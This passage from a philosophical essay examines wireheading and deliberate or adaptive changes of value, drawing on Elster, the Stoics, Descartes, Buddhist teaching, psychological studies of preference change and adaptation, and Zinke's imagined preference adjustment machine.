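The argument does not apply to an agent that values only its own pleasure, because such an agent has no values about the world. Wireheading gives this agent what it wants, and since the agent can feel the pleasure, it can also meet the awareness requirement. Hedonism and the desire theory both imply that wireheading is good for this agent, although they have conflicting implications in Mara's case.

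Pleasure satisfies this agent's values only if the agent wants pleasure itself, whatever its source. If B-19's electrode gave him a strong urge and not much pleasure, it would have been little use to this agent. An agent that wanted the pleasure of being loved by someone who really did love it would have a value about the world, which no device in its own head could satisfy. Pleasure can also fail to satisfy a value about experience. Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured, though it gets no enjoyment from it. Giving the pig intense pleasure would be the opposite of what it wants.

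People who accept Nozick's machine may care about more than pleasure. Rowland suggests that many of them value reality but think a great deal of extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this, because 87 per cent preferred the machine to prison but only 50 per cent preferred it to Monaco. The results also fit people who care only about pleasure, who would have had reason to leave for Monaco if life there was more enjoyable.

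### Can someone be mistaken about not wanting it?

Wei Dai suggested in an online discussion that a friendly AI, an imagined system that would work out what is best for people, might tell those who don't want to be wireheaded that they would want it if they knew what it felt like. Sotala replied, in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, that no such argument can show that people are wrong about what they want.

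Part of the reply is that wanting differs from liking. Depending on how the device works, a wirehead could desperately want more, not care whether it continued, or enjoy every minute and still want it to stop. So her attitude afterwards may be a product of the wiring. Sotala then imagines "anti-wireheading", in which someone rewires a person to feel excruciating pain and also to seek more of it. Afterwards, she would resist any attempt to free her, but hardly anyone would conclude that she had been mistaken not to want this beforehand.

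Commenters on the essay questioned the idea that wants can never be mistaken. One described a person who doesn't want to try sushi, gives in to a friend and then eats it all the time. He seems to have been wrong about sushi. Another pointed out that he wrongly expected to dislike sushi, while a person who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it enormously.

In Wei Dai's ice cream example, you pick the red one because you like red, and an AI tells you that you would pick the blue one if you knew how both tasted. Sotala agreed that he would switch, but only because he had wanted the better-tasting ice cream all along. If he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, what the AI told him would not have changed his choice.

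Sotala's title claims too much, because a false belief can lead a person to refuse wireheading. If Mara turns down the drug because she thinks it would make her groggy, she may be wrong. But if she turns it down because she wants the woodland to stand, learning how good the drug feels gives her no reason to reconsider, since she never doubted that it would feel good. She might still be wrong to care so much about the woodland, but taking the drug wouldn't show her whether she is. If the drug stopped her caring, it would have changed her values as well as her feelings, which goes beyond wireheading into value-adjustment.

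## Adaptive preferences and deliberate changes of value

The fox who declares the grapes sour is the stock example of value-adjustment, although what he does in the fable is something else. In a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fox had other options. Altogether there are three things he might do:

- He could come to believe, falsely, that the grapes are sour.
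- He could stop wanting them.
- He could come to want not to eat them.

Only the fox's false belief that the grapes aren't sweet is a mistake about the facts, and it doesn't change his values, since he still wants sweet grapes. If he stops wanting the grapes, he has no desire about them to satisfy or frustrate. If he comes to want not to eat them, he has a new desire, which is satisfied as long as they stay out of reach.

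The three are easy to confuse in practice. When the fox says "They're sour", he might mean that the grapes are too sharp for his present taste. In that case he has changed his taste and is not mistaken about the grapes.

### Elster's mechanism

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the term "adaptive preference" its standard meaning. His chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), describes a causal process that takes place "behind my back", without the person intending or noticing it. It starts when a person wants things she cannot possibly have, which creates a tension known as cognitive dissonance. Elster follows the psychologist Leon Festinger in supposing that people have a drive to reduce this tension. The drive lowers the unavailable things in her ranking until her wants fit her options.

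Character planning can start from the same frustration, but here the person recognizes it, understands why she feels it, and sets out to change her wants so that she can satisfy more of them. She is acting on a higher-order desire. Elster's examples are the disciplines that the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza recommended.

A man who fails to get a promotion he badly wanted may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking about the situation. He may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which is an adaptive preference. Or he may rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that his humbler job allows, which is character planning. Elster concedes that the fox in the French version of the fable, who finds the grapes too green, is deluded about the grapes, so the story behind the phrase "sour grapes" is, strictly speaking, about wishful thinking.

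Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation, in which other people shape someone's wants on purpose, and from precommitment, in which a person limits her own options to suit wants she already has. For example, some couples marry partly to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim. In adaptation, by contrast, a person's wants result from the limits on her options. Precommitment can turn into adaptation if the couple later stay content only because it is hard to leave.

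### Learning, and wanting what is forbidden

People also change their minds because they learn things. Elster discusses an argument by the economist Amartya Sen about a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might not always dislike it. If he moves and comes to prefer city life, he may have discovered what it is like, or he may just have got used to it and resigned himself.

Suppose a man who prefers the country moves to the city and comes to prefer living there. Elster's test is to send him back to the country. If he promptly prefers the country again, his preference had adapted to his situation. If he had learned something about the city, going home wouldn't be enough to make him forget it. Elster doesn't offer this as a general test, because some addictions are also irreversible and a person can lose a preference he acquired by learning.

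The opposite of sour grapes is wanting something because one can't have it, which Elster calls counteradaptive preference. For example, someone might prefer to live in London whenever he is in Paris, and in Paris whenever he is in London. Elster thinks that nobody could choose to have such preferences, and that they must therefore come from some perverse drive.

They can also be ruinous. Elster gives numbers for an example by the economist von Weizsäcker, in which a man always wants more of whichever of two goods he has less of. He starts with ½ a unit of the first good and 1½ of the second. He then accepts ¾ and ½, then ¼ and ¾, then ⅜ and ¼, because each exchange gives him 50% more of the good he has less of. But his total falls from 2 units to 1.25, then 1, then 0.625, halving every two exchanges.

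### Elster's tests

Telling an adaptive preference from a planned one is harder, because both fit the person's options. In general, Elster says, one has to look at how the person came to have it. But he mentions several signs:

- **Overshooting.** The drive tends to make people too meek, so that they want less than they could have. A planner can aim for an exact fit.
- **Running down or building up.** The drive usually lowers what is out of reach, while a planner tries to raise what is within reach. A man in a less than perfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.
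- **Freedom to do otherwise.** If someone knows that she is free to do a thing and free not to do it, necessity did not produce her wish to do it. Having many wants beyond her reach is weaker evidence that she has not adapted.
- **No reversals.** Let R₁ be a person's preferences when one set of options is open to her, and R₂ her preferences when the set is different. There should be no *x* and *y* such that she strictly prefers *x* to *y* under R₁ and *y* to *x* under R₂.

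The last condition allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference, but it does not allow a preference to reverse. Elster imagines a free man who prefers being free to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and prefers being a prisoner to being a guard. Once inside the camp, he prefers being a guard to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

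Elster proposes this condition tentatively, and it seems too strict. Learning often reverses preferences, as it would for the labourer who discovered that he liked the city. The husband who cultivates his wife's good points would also fail the condition if he came to prefer her to the women who rejected him. Under the condition, Mara may be indifferent between the woodland and the bare hillside, but she may not prefer the hillside, however openly and deliberately she brings herself to do so. An agent that rewrote its values to want exactly the world it had would therefore fail the condition, unless it had already wanted that world.

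### Three other ways to draw the line

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) complains that Elster never explains how adaptation differs from character planning. The difference can't be that adaptation has causes, because character planning has causes too. Nor can it be that adaptation is unconscious, because hunger usually arises unconsciously too, and there is nothing wrong with being hungry.

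Elster's contrast between a drive and a higher-order desire looks more promising, but higher-order desires can have bad origins too. Colburn borrows an example from Marilyn Friedman of a wife brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order desire has shaped a lower one. But she may have that higher-order desire only because her society offered independent women so little.

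Luc Bovens, Colburn and Donald Bruckner each draw the line differently, and an invented case helps to compare their views. Ilona is a singer who has always preferred performing to teaching. An illness ruins her voice, she takes up teaching, and two years later she says she prefers it. Elster's signs don't help much in her case, because she isn't free to perform, her preference has reversed, and nobody can restore her voice to see whether she would return to the stage.

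In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn summarises the idea, someone with sour grapes changes her preference for a particular thing without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. A character planner can also revise her reasons for the preference.

Suppose Ilona now calls her old singing career a waste of time but still believes that singing to a full house is the best thing a musician can do. Her preference for teaching over performing no longer fits her beliefs about what makes a musical career good. If she has come to think that teaching people to sing is as fine an achievement as performing, her preferences are consistent again.

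David Zimmerman objected, rightly it seems, that looking at the content of preferences misses some kinds of adaptation. A thorough enough drive could change Ilona's reasons as well as her ranking. She might come to despise opera, its audiences and anyone who wants applause, and her preferences would then be perfectly coherent but still a case of sour grapes.

**Covert influence.** Colburn calls an influence on a person's preference covert if it has to stay hidden from her, because it would no longer be the explanation for her preference if she knew about it. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience want ice cream in the interval. They would say they want it because it tastes good. If they learned about the frames, they might find reasons of their own for wanting it or disown the craving, and either way the frames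 would no longer be the whole explanation. Similarly, the fox can't believe the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

Colburn thinks covert influence is bad because it undermines autonomy, which means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. An unnoticed influence isn't always covert. If Ilona prefers teaching only because belittling the stage spares her grief, and she couldn't keep belittling it once she realised this, the influence is covert. But if she can say, "I would never have found out how much I love this if I hadn't lost my voice", and still love teaching as much, the influence isn't covert, even though she never planned the change.

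That second possibility is awkward for Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is. Ilona came to love teaching without planning to, because her options had shrunk, and she still loves it when she knows this. One could deny that this is an adaptive preference, but then many everyday adjustments to loss would not count as adaptive either. Colburn also mentions in a footnote that someone who had failed to change her own character might openly hire an expert in covert techniques. She would make that decision herself, although she couldn't know how the techniques worked on her.

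**Endorsement.** Bruckner's test, quoted in Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, is that an adaptive preference is rational, whatever its origin, if the person "would endorse it upon reflection". Breakey's example is Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Likewise, if Ilona faced her grief and still valued teaching, it wouldn't matter that she had first taken to it as an escape.

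This seems the right way to treat most preferences, since few people could vouch for the origins of all their tastes. But people reflect using the attitudes they already have, and the process that shaped a preference may have shaped those attitudes too. Friedman's obedient wife might sincerely endorse her obedience. Endorsement is more convincing when the person has to consider what she lost and how she stopped minding.

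| Why Ilona prefers teaching | Bovens: coherent? | Colburn: free of covert influence? | Bruckner: endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She belittles the stage to avoid grief, but her reasons still favour performing | No | No | Probably not |
| She belittles the stage to avoid grief, and her reasons have changed to match | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| She grew to love teaching and knows that losing her voice led her to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
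| She deliberately set out to value teaching, and succeeded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Colburn and Bruckner can disagree about the second row. Colburn's test concerns what explains Ilona's preference now, while Bruckner's concerns whether she would still have it after thinking it over. If facing her grief would make her miss the stage again, her preference fails both tests. If she would find good reasons to go on teaching, Colburn can still say that she hasn't yet decided for herself, while Bruckner can say that her preference is rational.

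None of the three tests rules out a complete change of values. An agent that deliberately rewrote everything it cared about could have coherent values, know exactly where they came from and, judging by its new values, endorse them wholeheartedly.

### Between a drive and a discipline

Most people who get over a loss adapt differently from both the fox with its sour grapes and the Stoics. Breakey describes people who tell themselves to grow up, burn old photographs or force themselves to get out of the house. They are shaping their desires, but with nothing like a Stoic's training. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Greek schools that thought it unwise to want what one is unlikely to get. A person drops a desire because, given her situation, having it makes her unhappy, and she may do so methodically or almost without thinking.

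Breakey gives four reasons this should make her happier. She avoids disappointment, she stops worrying about something she can't control, she escapes the discomfort of wanting, and she no longer neglects her other desires to put effort into a hopeless pursuit.

According to Breakey, the people Elster has in mind often still want the thing they can't have, but they learn to associate it with disgust or scorn and make a habit of thinking about its defects. This would explain why they overshoot, and why they recover so quickly when the lover or the promotion becomes available after all. If Breakey is right, many cases of sour grapes are not value-adjustment, because the original values are still there.

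### Deleting, replacing and making conditional

The fox's options suggest two ways of changing a desire, and the Stoics add another. A person can:

- **delete** it, so that she no longer wants the thing;
- **replace** it with a desire for something that is the case;
- make it **conditional**, so that she wants the thing only if some condition holds.

Mara wanted the woodland to remain standing, and her desire had a strength of 6. When the woodland is felled, that desire counts for −6 on the simple desire theory. If she deletes the desire, it counts for 0. If she replaces it with an equally strong desire for the open hillside, the new desire counts for +6. If she had wanted the woodland to remain standing only while she had some power to protect it, her desire would have lapsed once she had none, and it would also count for 0.

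### Epictetus and Chrysippus

Epictetus, a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in the first and second centuries, seems at first to recommend replacing one's desires wholesale. In the *Handbook*, compiled by his pupil Arrian, he advises people to wish for events to happen the way they actually happen, rather than ask for events to match their wishes. He says that if they manage this, their lives will go smoothly.

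The rest of the *Handbook* gives this a narrower meaning. Epictetus distinguishes what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputation. He warns, in a passage Breakey quotes, that anyone who desires things outside her control "must necessarily be disappointed". He tells beginners to give up all desire for now, which is deletion. They must still choose and avoid things in daily life, but should do so lightly and "with reservation".

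Seneca, an earlier Roman Stoic, explains this reservation as a condition: the traveller intends to sail unless something prevents him. If a storm keeps the ship in harbour, he hasn't failed to get what he wanted. Epictetus adds a second aim that events can't defeat. Someone going to the public baths should remember that people there splash, jostle and steal, and should want both to bathe and to keep his will in good order. If a thief takes his clothes, he can still keep his will in good order.

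If Mara attached a proviso to her desire after the trees had gone, she would be changing the desire to fit the facts. Someone who adopts a proviso beforehand isn't doing this, but the proviso can still be too broad. If a father wants his daughter to live unless she dies, nothing could frustrate his desire, and it is hard to see how having it differs from not minding whether she lives.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, is more willing to replace one desire with another. His books are lost, but Epictetus reports him saying in the *Discourses* that as long as he doesn't know what is coming, he will pursue what suits his nature, such as health. If he knew that he was fated to be ill now, he would want to be ill. A foot, if it had a mind, would want to get muddy because its owner has somewhere to go.

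Chrysippus would be changing his wants, but not what he wants most, which is to play his part in the order of nature. Once he learns that this order includes his illness, he wants the illness for the sake of the order, much as someone might switch to the blue ice cream on learning that it tastes better. This doesn't excuse him from seeking treatment, because people hardly ever know that they are fated to be ill, and until they do, they have reason to send for the doctor. According to Cicero's *On Fate*, Chrysippus told those who thought fate made effort pointless that a patient's recovery and his calling the doctor may be fated together.

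The Stoics held that virtue is the only good, so they did not advise people to value whatever happens to be the case. Health and wealth are "indifferent", meaning neither good nor bad, although it is usually reasonable to choose them. A Stoic who falls ill accepts the illness without deciding that it is good. If she has behaved like a coward, she must not reconcile herself to that by coming to value cowardice. If Mara had been a Stoic, she could have fought hard for the woodland and then accepted its loss, but she would have had no reason to start valuing the stumps that replaced it.

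This consent also rests on the Stoics' belief that a divine reason arranges events for the best, which gave them grounds for wanting even an illness to happen. Someone who doesn't believe this may still have good reason to stop minding what she can't change, but wanting it to happen is much harder to justify.

### Descartes

Descartes gives similar advice without the divine plan, and recommends deleting desires. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the third maxim of his provisional moral code is to try to master himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He thinks that people naturally desire only what they regard as possible in some way. So he will get used to believing that only his thoughts are entirely in his power, and that whatever he still lacks after doing his best is absolutely impossible for him.

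Descartes expects his desires to follow. We don't regret not owning the kingdoms of China or Mexico, or wish for bodies as hard as diamond or wings like a bird's. Similarly, he says, we won't wish to be healthy when ill or free when in prison. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Breakey cites, agrees about the wings because she thinks people are better off for having given up a childhood wish to fly.

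Prison is a harder example for Descartes's method, because prisoners do sometimes get out. The method changes desires by changing beliefs about what is possible, and those beliefs can be false. A prisoner who stops trying the door because he has taught himself that escape is impossible may be making a more important mistake than the fox, who was wrong about the taste of the grapes. The method therefore depends heavily on the condition that a person has first "done his best". Descartes admits that seeing things this way takes long practice and repeated meditation.

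### Buddhist teaching on craving

The discourse that Buddhists regard as the Buddha's first sermon counts not getting what one wants as a form of suffering. It traces suffering to craving (*taṇhā* in Pali, literally "thirst") for sensual pleasures, for continued existence, and for non-existence. Its remedy is to give up craving completely.

This is also deletion, but it removes a whole way of wanting rather than one hopeless desire. Replacement would not help, because everything people might become attached to is impermanent. If Mara learned to crave the open hillside, she would suffer again when the trees grew back. A Buddhist therefore has a reason to reject the most extreme value-adjustment, in which an agent wants exactly the world it has, because that world will change.

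A person can give up craving and still have aims. In another early discourse, a brahmin objects that one would need a desire to get rid of desire, so the task could never end. The Buddha's disciple Ananda replies by asking whether the brahmin had wanted to come to the park, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. The *Metta Sutta*, an early text on loving-kindness, also teaches its readers to wish for all beings to be happy, which is plainly a wish about the world.

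In an epigraph in Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm compares the fox with a Buddhist. Kolm writes that calling the grapes too green would be good Buddhism, except that the fox relies on an illusion about the grapes when he should expose the illusion in his desire.

Elster agrees with Leibniz that some restlessness is essential to the happiness of created beings, and thinks the Buddhists are wrong to see only misery in frustration. He concludes that a person who sensibly plans her own desires should keep a few that are slightly beyond what she can get. This is a psychological claim, but he cites philosophers rather than experiments to support it. If he is right, a person who matched her values perfectly to the world would be less content than if she had left a few wants unsatisfied.

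Elster also became less confident that people can plan their characters at all. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he admits that he was too enthusiastic about the idea in an earlier book, and calls it hubris to think that one can be master of one's soul. Some states come about only when we aren't aiming at them. Holton notes that most insomniacs make things worse by trying to fall asleep, and trying not to care about something may well backfire in the same way.

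## How far people change their wants, and how they fare

It is easy to stipulate that Mara comes to want the bare hillside, but harder to say whether people can change that much. Suppose that two years after the felling she is cheerful again. There are at least three possible explanations:

- She thinks less of the woodland than she used to.
- Her mood has recovered, but she would have the trees back tomorrow if she could.
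- She has given up on the woodland and thrown herself into something else, such as running the village school.

If her mood has recovered but nothing else has changed, she still has the same value and it is still unsatisfied. Her values have changed only if she sincerely thinks less of the woodland or has replaced one goal with another. Psychologists have studied all three changes, mostly with different methods, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

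### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm introduced the classic experiment on preference change in 1956. People rate or rank a set of things, such as posters, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate the whole set again. Typically the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Psychologists call this combined change the "spread" and have explained it by cognitive dissonance, the tension that Elster also blames for sour grapes. On this account, turning down something good is uncomfortable, so people decide that it wasn't so good.

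Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out in 2010 that the spread between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected options would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates two posters 7 out of 10, although on an average day she would give one 6.5 and the other 7.5. When she chooses between them, she will probably take the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings will tend to move towards 6.5 and 7.5. The experimenter then records a spread of one point, although her choice only revealed a preference she already had.

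Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with participants whose preferences never changed. The gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected options still widened clearly after difficult choices, and hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so half a century of results that seemed to support the theory could have come from noisy ratings.

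Chen and Risen then measured the problem in people. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among those who chose first, and by 1.75 places among the others, who had not yet made the choice or learned that they would have to. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive whichever print they chose. The figures were 1.94 and 0.94 places, and the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

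Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed preferences must produce a positive spread. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* gives a counterexample in which fixed preferences can produce a spread in either direction. Brehm's design is still flawed, because a sound test should show no spread when preferences are fixed.

Later experimenters found ways round the problem. One was to have people make a "blind" choice, which *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes: they feel that they are choosing but actually are not, so the "choice" can't reveal what they already preferred. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with corrected designs and 2,191 participants in all. They found an average effect of d = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence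 that unpublished failures had inflated it. (Cohen's d expresses a difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much people ordinarily vary. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.)

Chen and Risen's own results are closer to this than their reputation as critics suggests. Their means and standard deviations imply an effect size (d) of about 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. So choosing probably changes preferences a little, although Brehm's design exaggerates how much.

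But a preference between two middling art prints is very different from a value. The students hardly preferred one print to the other at first, so a small push was enough to make them favor one. Someone would have to change much more to prefer her fifteenth-ranked print to her first, let alone for Mara to prefer stumps to trees.

### Arguing for what one opposes

Dissonance theorists also predict that people who argue against their own opinion will move towards the position they argued for. The effect should be stronger when they feel free to refuse, because they then can't blame the experimenter. For a long time, small experiments seemed to support this. One from 1983, with ten students in each group, found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, which is implausibly large.

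Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a modified version in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and included 3,822 in the main analysis. In most laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other policies the university might look into.

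Afterwards everyone rated the unpopular policy from 1 (strongly against) to 9 (strongly in favour):

| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 |

Being free to refuse made no difference to how students rated the policy (d = −0.03), but writing arguments for it did. Students who chose to argue for it rated it about half a point higher than those who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), though they still firmly opposed it.

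It isn't clear that discomfort caused even this half-point. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group. But among those free to refuse, the more uncomfortable a student felt, the less she favoured the policy afterwards. Perhaps the students with the strongest opinions felt worst and changed their views least. Or perhaps some students persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which is closer to learning than to sour grapes.

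Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students who were simply told to write still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that the corresponding group felt even freer in nine earlier studies, whose results researchers took to support the theory. They accept that the objection has some merit and say that they tested one design, not dissonance theory as a whole, but that design was one of the most popular in the field. Elster assumed a drive strong enough to reorder what people want without their noticing, and the evidence for such a drive now looks weaker than when he wrote.

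### Sour grapes in the laboratory

Neither of these designs covers failure, which was the fox's problem. *Greener grass or sour grapes* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments on failure by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants. In five, people did a practice round of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback, which the experimenters assigned at random. In the other, the feedback concerned their academic performance. Participants then predicted how happy a top result would make them in future.

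Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* describes how researchers tested whether failure makes success seem sweeter, as in Elster's cases of people who want things because they can't have them, or less appealing, as in the fable of the fox and the grapes. The results fit the fable better, because people who had received poor feedback expected less happiness from a top score than people who had received good feedback did. But when the researchers gave everyone a top score on the real test, both groups were equally happy with it.

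So those who had failed were wrong about how success would feel. Their mistake is closer to the fox's false belief that the grapes are sour than to a change in what he wants. Some of them may also have cared less about the test for a while, which their predictions about happiness can't rule out because they don't measure desire directly. If so, the change was shallow, since one good result undid it. Elster's standard for the farm labourer was whether his old preference came back when his old options did, and by that standard these people had adapted rather than learned anything.

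People also adjust to events that didn't result from their own choices or failures. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports two studies in which people changed their judgements of how desirable a future political or social outcome would be, though they weren't responsible for it. A "sweet lemon" is an unwelcome outcome that people talk themselves into liking. Of the findings in these experiments, this is the closest to Mara coming to like the hillside, but the studies measured what people said about an outcome in advance, and those judgements may not last once people have to live with it.

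### Giving up goals and taking up others

Outside the laboratory, people give up careers, marriages and hopes of having children. Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues divide this into *disengaging*, which means to stop pursuing a goal and let go of it, and *re-engaging*, which means to take up another. These correspond roughly to deleting a desire and replacing it.

The most recent large review, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,421 results from 235 studies. The table gives its average correlations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

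| | Disengaging | Re-engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (such as life satisfaction and good mood) | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0.26 (0.20 to 0.32) |
| Distress (such as depression, anxiety and stress) | −0.12 (−0.17 to −0.07) | −0.21 (−0.25 to −0.17) |
| Physical or social impairment | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.31) | −0.15 (−0.31 to 0.01) |

People who let go of goals more readily are slightly less distressed but no happier, while those who readily find new goals are both less distressed and happier. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people, which Riddell and colleagues cite, also found that quality of life was less strongly linked to letting go of goals (0.08) than to finding new ones (0.19).

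These relationships are modest. Differences in re-engaging account for about 7 per cent of the variation in wellbeing (a correlation of 0.26), and differences in disengaging account for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in distress. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since optimistic and cheerful people take up new goals more readily. About 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments, and these found similar correlations of 0.29 between re-engaging and wellbeing and −0.12 between disengaging and distress. But results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that journals had favoured positive findings. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality.

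It is also unclear how many of these people changed their values. Most of the studies used a questionnaire about how people usually respond when they have to give up a goal, and didn't check whether any particular desire had changed. A person can stop pursuing something and still want it, which Wrosch and others think is bad for her. Re-engaging also includes finding another way to achieve the same end. If Mara replants the hillside, she has a new goal but the same value. If she settles for saving a single copse, she has scaled her value down. She has exchanged one value for another only if she takes up the school and stops minding about the trees.

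Even then, she would not have come to want something that is already the case, such as the open hillside. The people in these studies took up goals they still had to work for, and re-engaging seems to help most when they make progress. That fits Elster's suggestion that people are better off with a few wants slightly beyond their reach. The findings don't support the idea that people would be equally content wanting what they already have.

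### Disability, unemployment and bereavement

The best-known evidence that people adapt to almost anything is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents, 22 lottery winners and 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed people rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, compared with 4.00 for the winners and 3.82 for the others. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the rest, though popular accounts often say that the groups were equally happy. The victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale, which may be what surprised people.

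*Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used yearly surveys of the same people to track how their happiness changed when they became disabled. It followed 679 Germans for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for a shorter time. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2008) also used British survey data but was more optimistic. It estimated that people recover between 30 and 50 per cent of the happiness they lose, depending on how severe the disability is.

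The German survey also covers unemployment and bereavement. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) reports that people who lost their jobs became less satisfied with life and, on average, did not return to their old level even after finding work again. Finding work satisfied their desire for a job but did not fully restore their felt satisfaction. Widows and widowers did better, on average regaining most of the satisfaction they had lost, although this took most of a decade.

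None of these surveys asked whether people still wanted what they had lost. A widow whose life satisfaction has recovered may want her husband back as much as ever. Kidney patients are a clearer case. Riis and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave hand-held computers to 49 patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people and asked about their moods at random moments for a week. The two groups' moods hardly differed. Yet people on dialysis join waiting lists for transplants, so their good moods don't prove that they don't want a new kidney.

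A recovered mood is therefore poor evidence that someone has adjusted their values, and people may not need to adjust them to feel better. Mara could get much of her peace of mind back just by waiting, and still want the woodland.

### What Mara could manage

Riddell and colleagues combined six studies of "mental contrasting", which means picturing what one wishes for and then the obstacles in the way. Practising it had a correlation of 0.30 with taking up new goals, although the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.58. Being told that a goal doesn't suit them seems to help people let go of it (a correlation of 0.45, from only three studies). This gives some support to Descartes, who thought that people stop wanting what they have come to regard as impossible.

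However, people find it harder to abandon goals that express their own interests and sense of who they are than goals they pursue under pressure. Values are goals of the first kind, so the changes that would matter most to Mara are probably the hardest to make. With time and a new project, she might well come to want the woodland less, and the evidence on re-engaging suggests that the project would make her feel somewhat better. But wanting the bare hillside as much as she once wanted the woodland would be a far larger change than the half-point shifts and reordered posters in the experiments. A few people may manage it, perhaps after years of the kind of practice the Stoics recommended, but these studies give her little reason to expect it.

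## Making every value satisfied, compared with wireheading

On this evidence, people can barely adjust their own preferences, but Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that could do it for them. It first deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences, then creates preferences, as strong as possible, for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, anyone who plugs in will badly want it to be even. Once everybody has plugged in, they all want the world to be as it is.

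Preference utilitarianism, as Zinke defines it, implies that people have a duty to plug in themselves and everyone else. She usually finds this hard to accept. She says readers who don't mind it can skip the rest of her paper.

### Two cases for changing what people want

Zinke still thinks that changing preferences is sometimes right. One of her cases is Ann, the teenager with the terrible voice who longs to be a pop star. Singing lessons won't help, so Ann's preferences can be satisfied only if she comes to want something else. Her parents might encourage her to paint or play sport, or introduce her to punk.

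In the other case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and won't travel separately. Nothing could satisfy both wishes, so a friend who wants them both to get what they want has to change somebody's mind.

These cases may be persuasive partly because the methods are gentle. Ann could take up painting and still decide she would rather sing. If her parents secretly gave her a drug that erased the wish overnight, far fewer people would approve, although Ann might end up with just as many satisfied preferences. A preference utilitarian can point to side effects, such as the loss of trust if Ann found out, but can't object to the method itself.

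Ann also wants nobody to interfere with her dream, and the machine seems to violate this higher-order desire. Zinke replies that the machine should start with the highest-order preference, removing Ann's wish to be left alone before her wish to be a star, so that it violates no remaining preference. If there is no highest-order preference, the machine changes all the relevant preferences at once.

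This works if we only count satisfied preferences, but it would also override any protest. However strongly Mara wanted to go on caring about the woodland, the machine could remove that desire before changing her concern for the woodland itself. Refusing to be changed would protect nobody, and that may be a reason to doubt that the amount of satisfied preference is all that counts.

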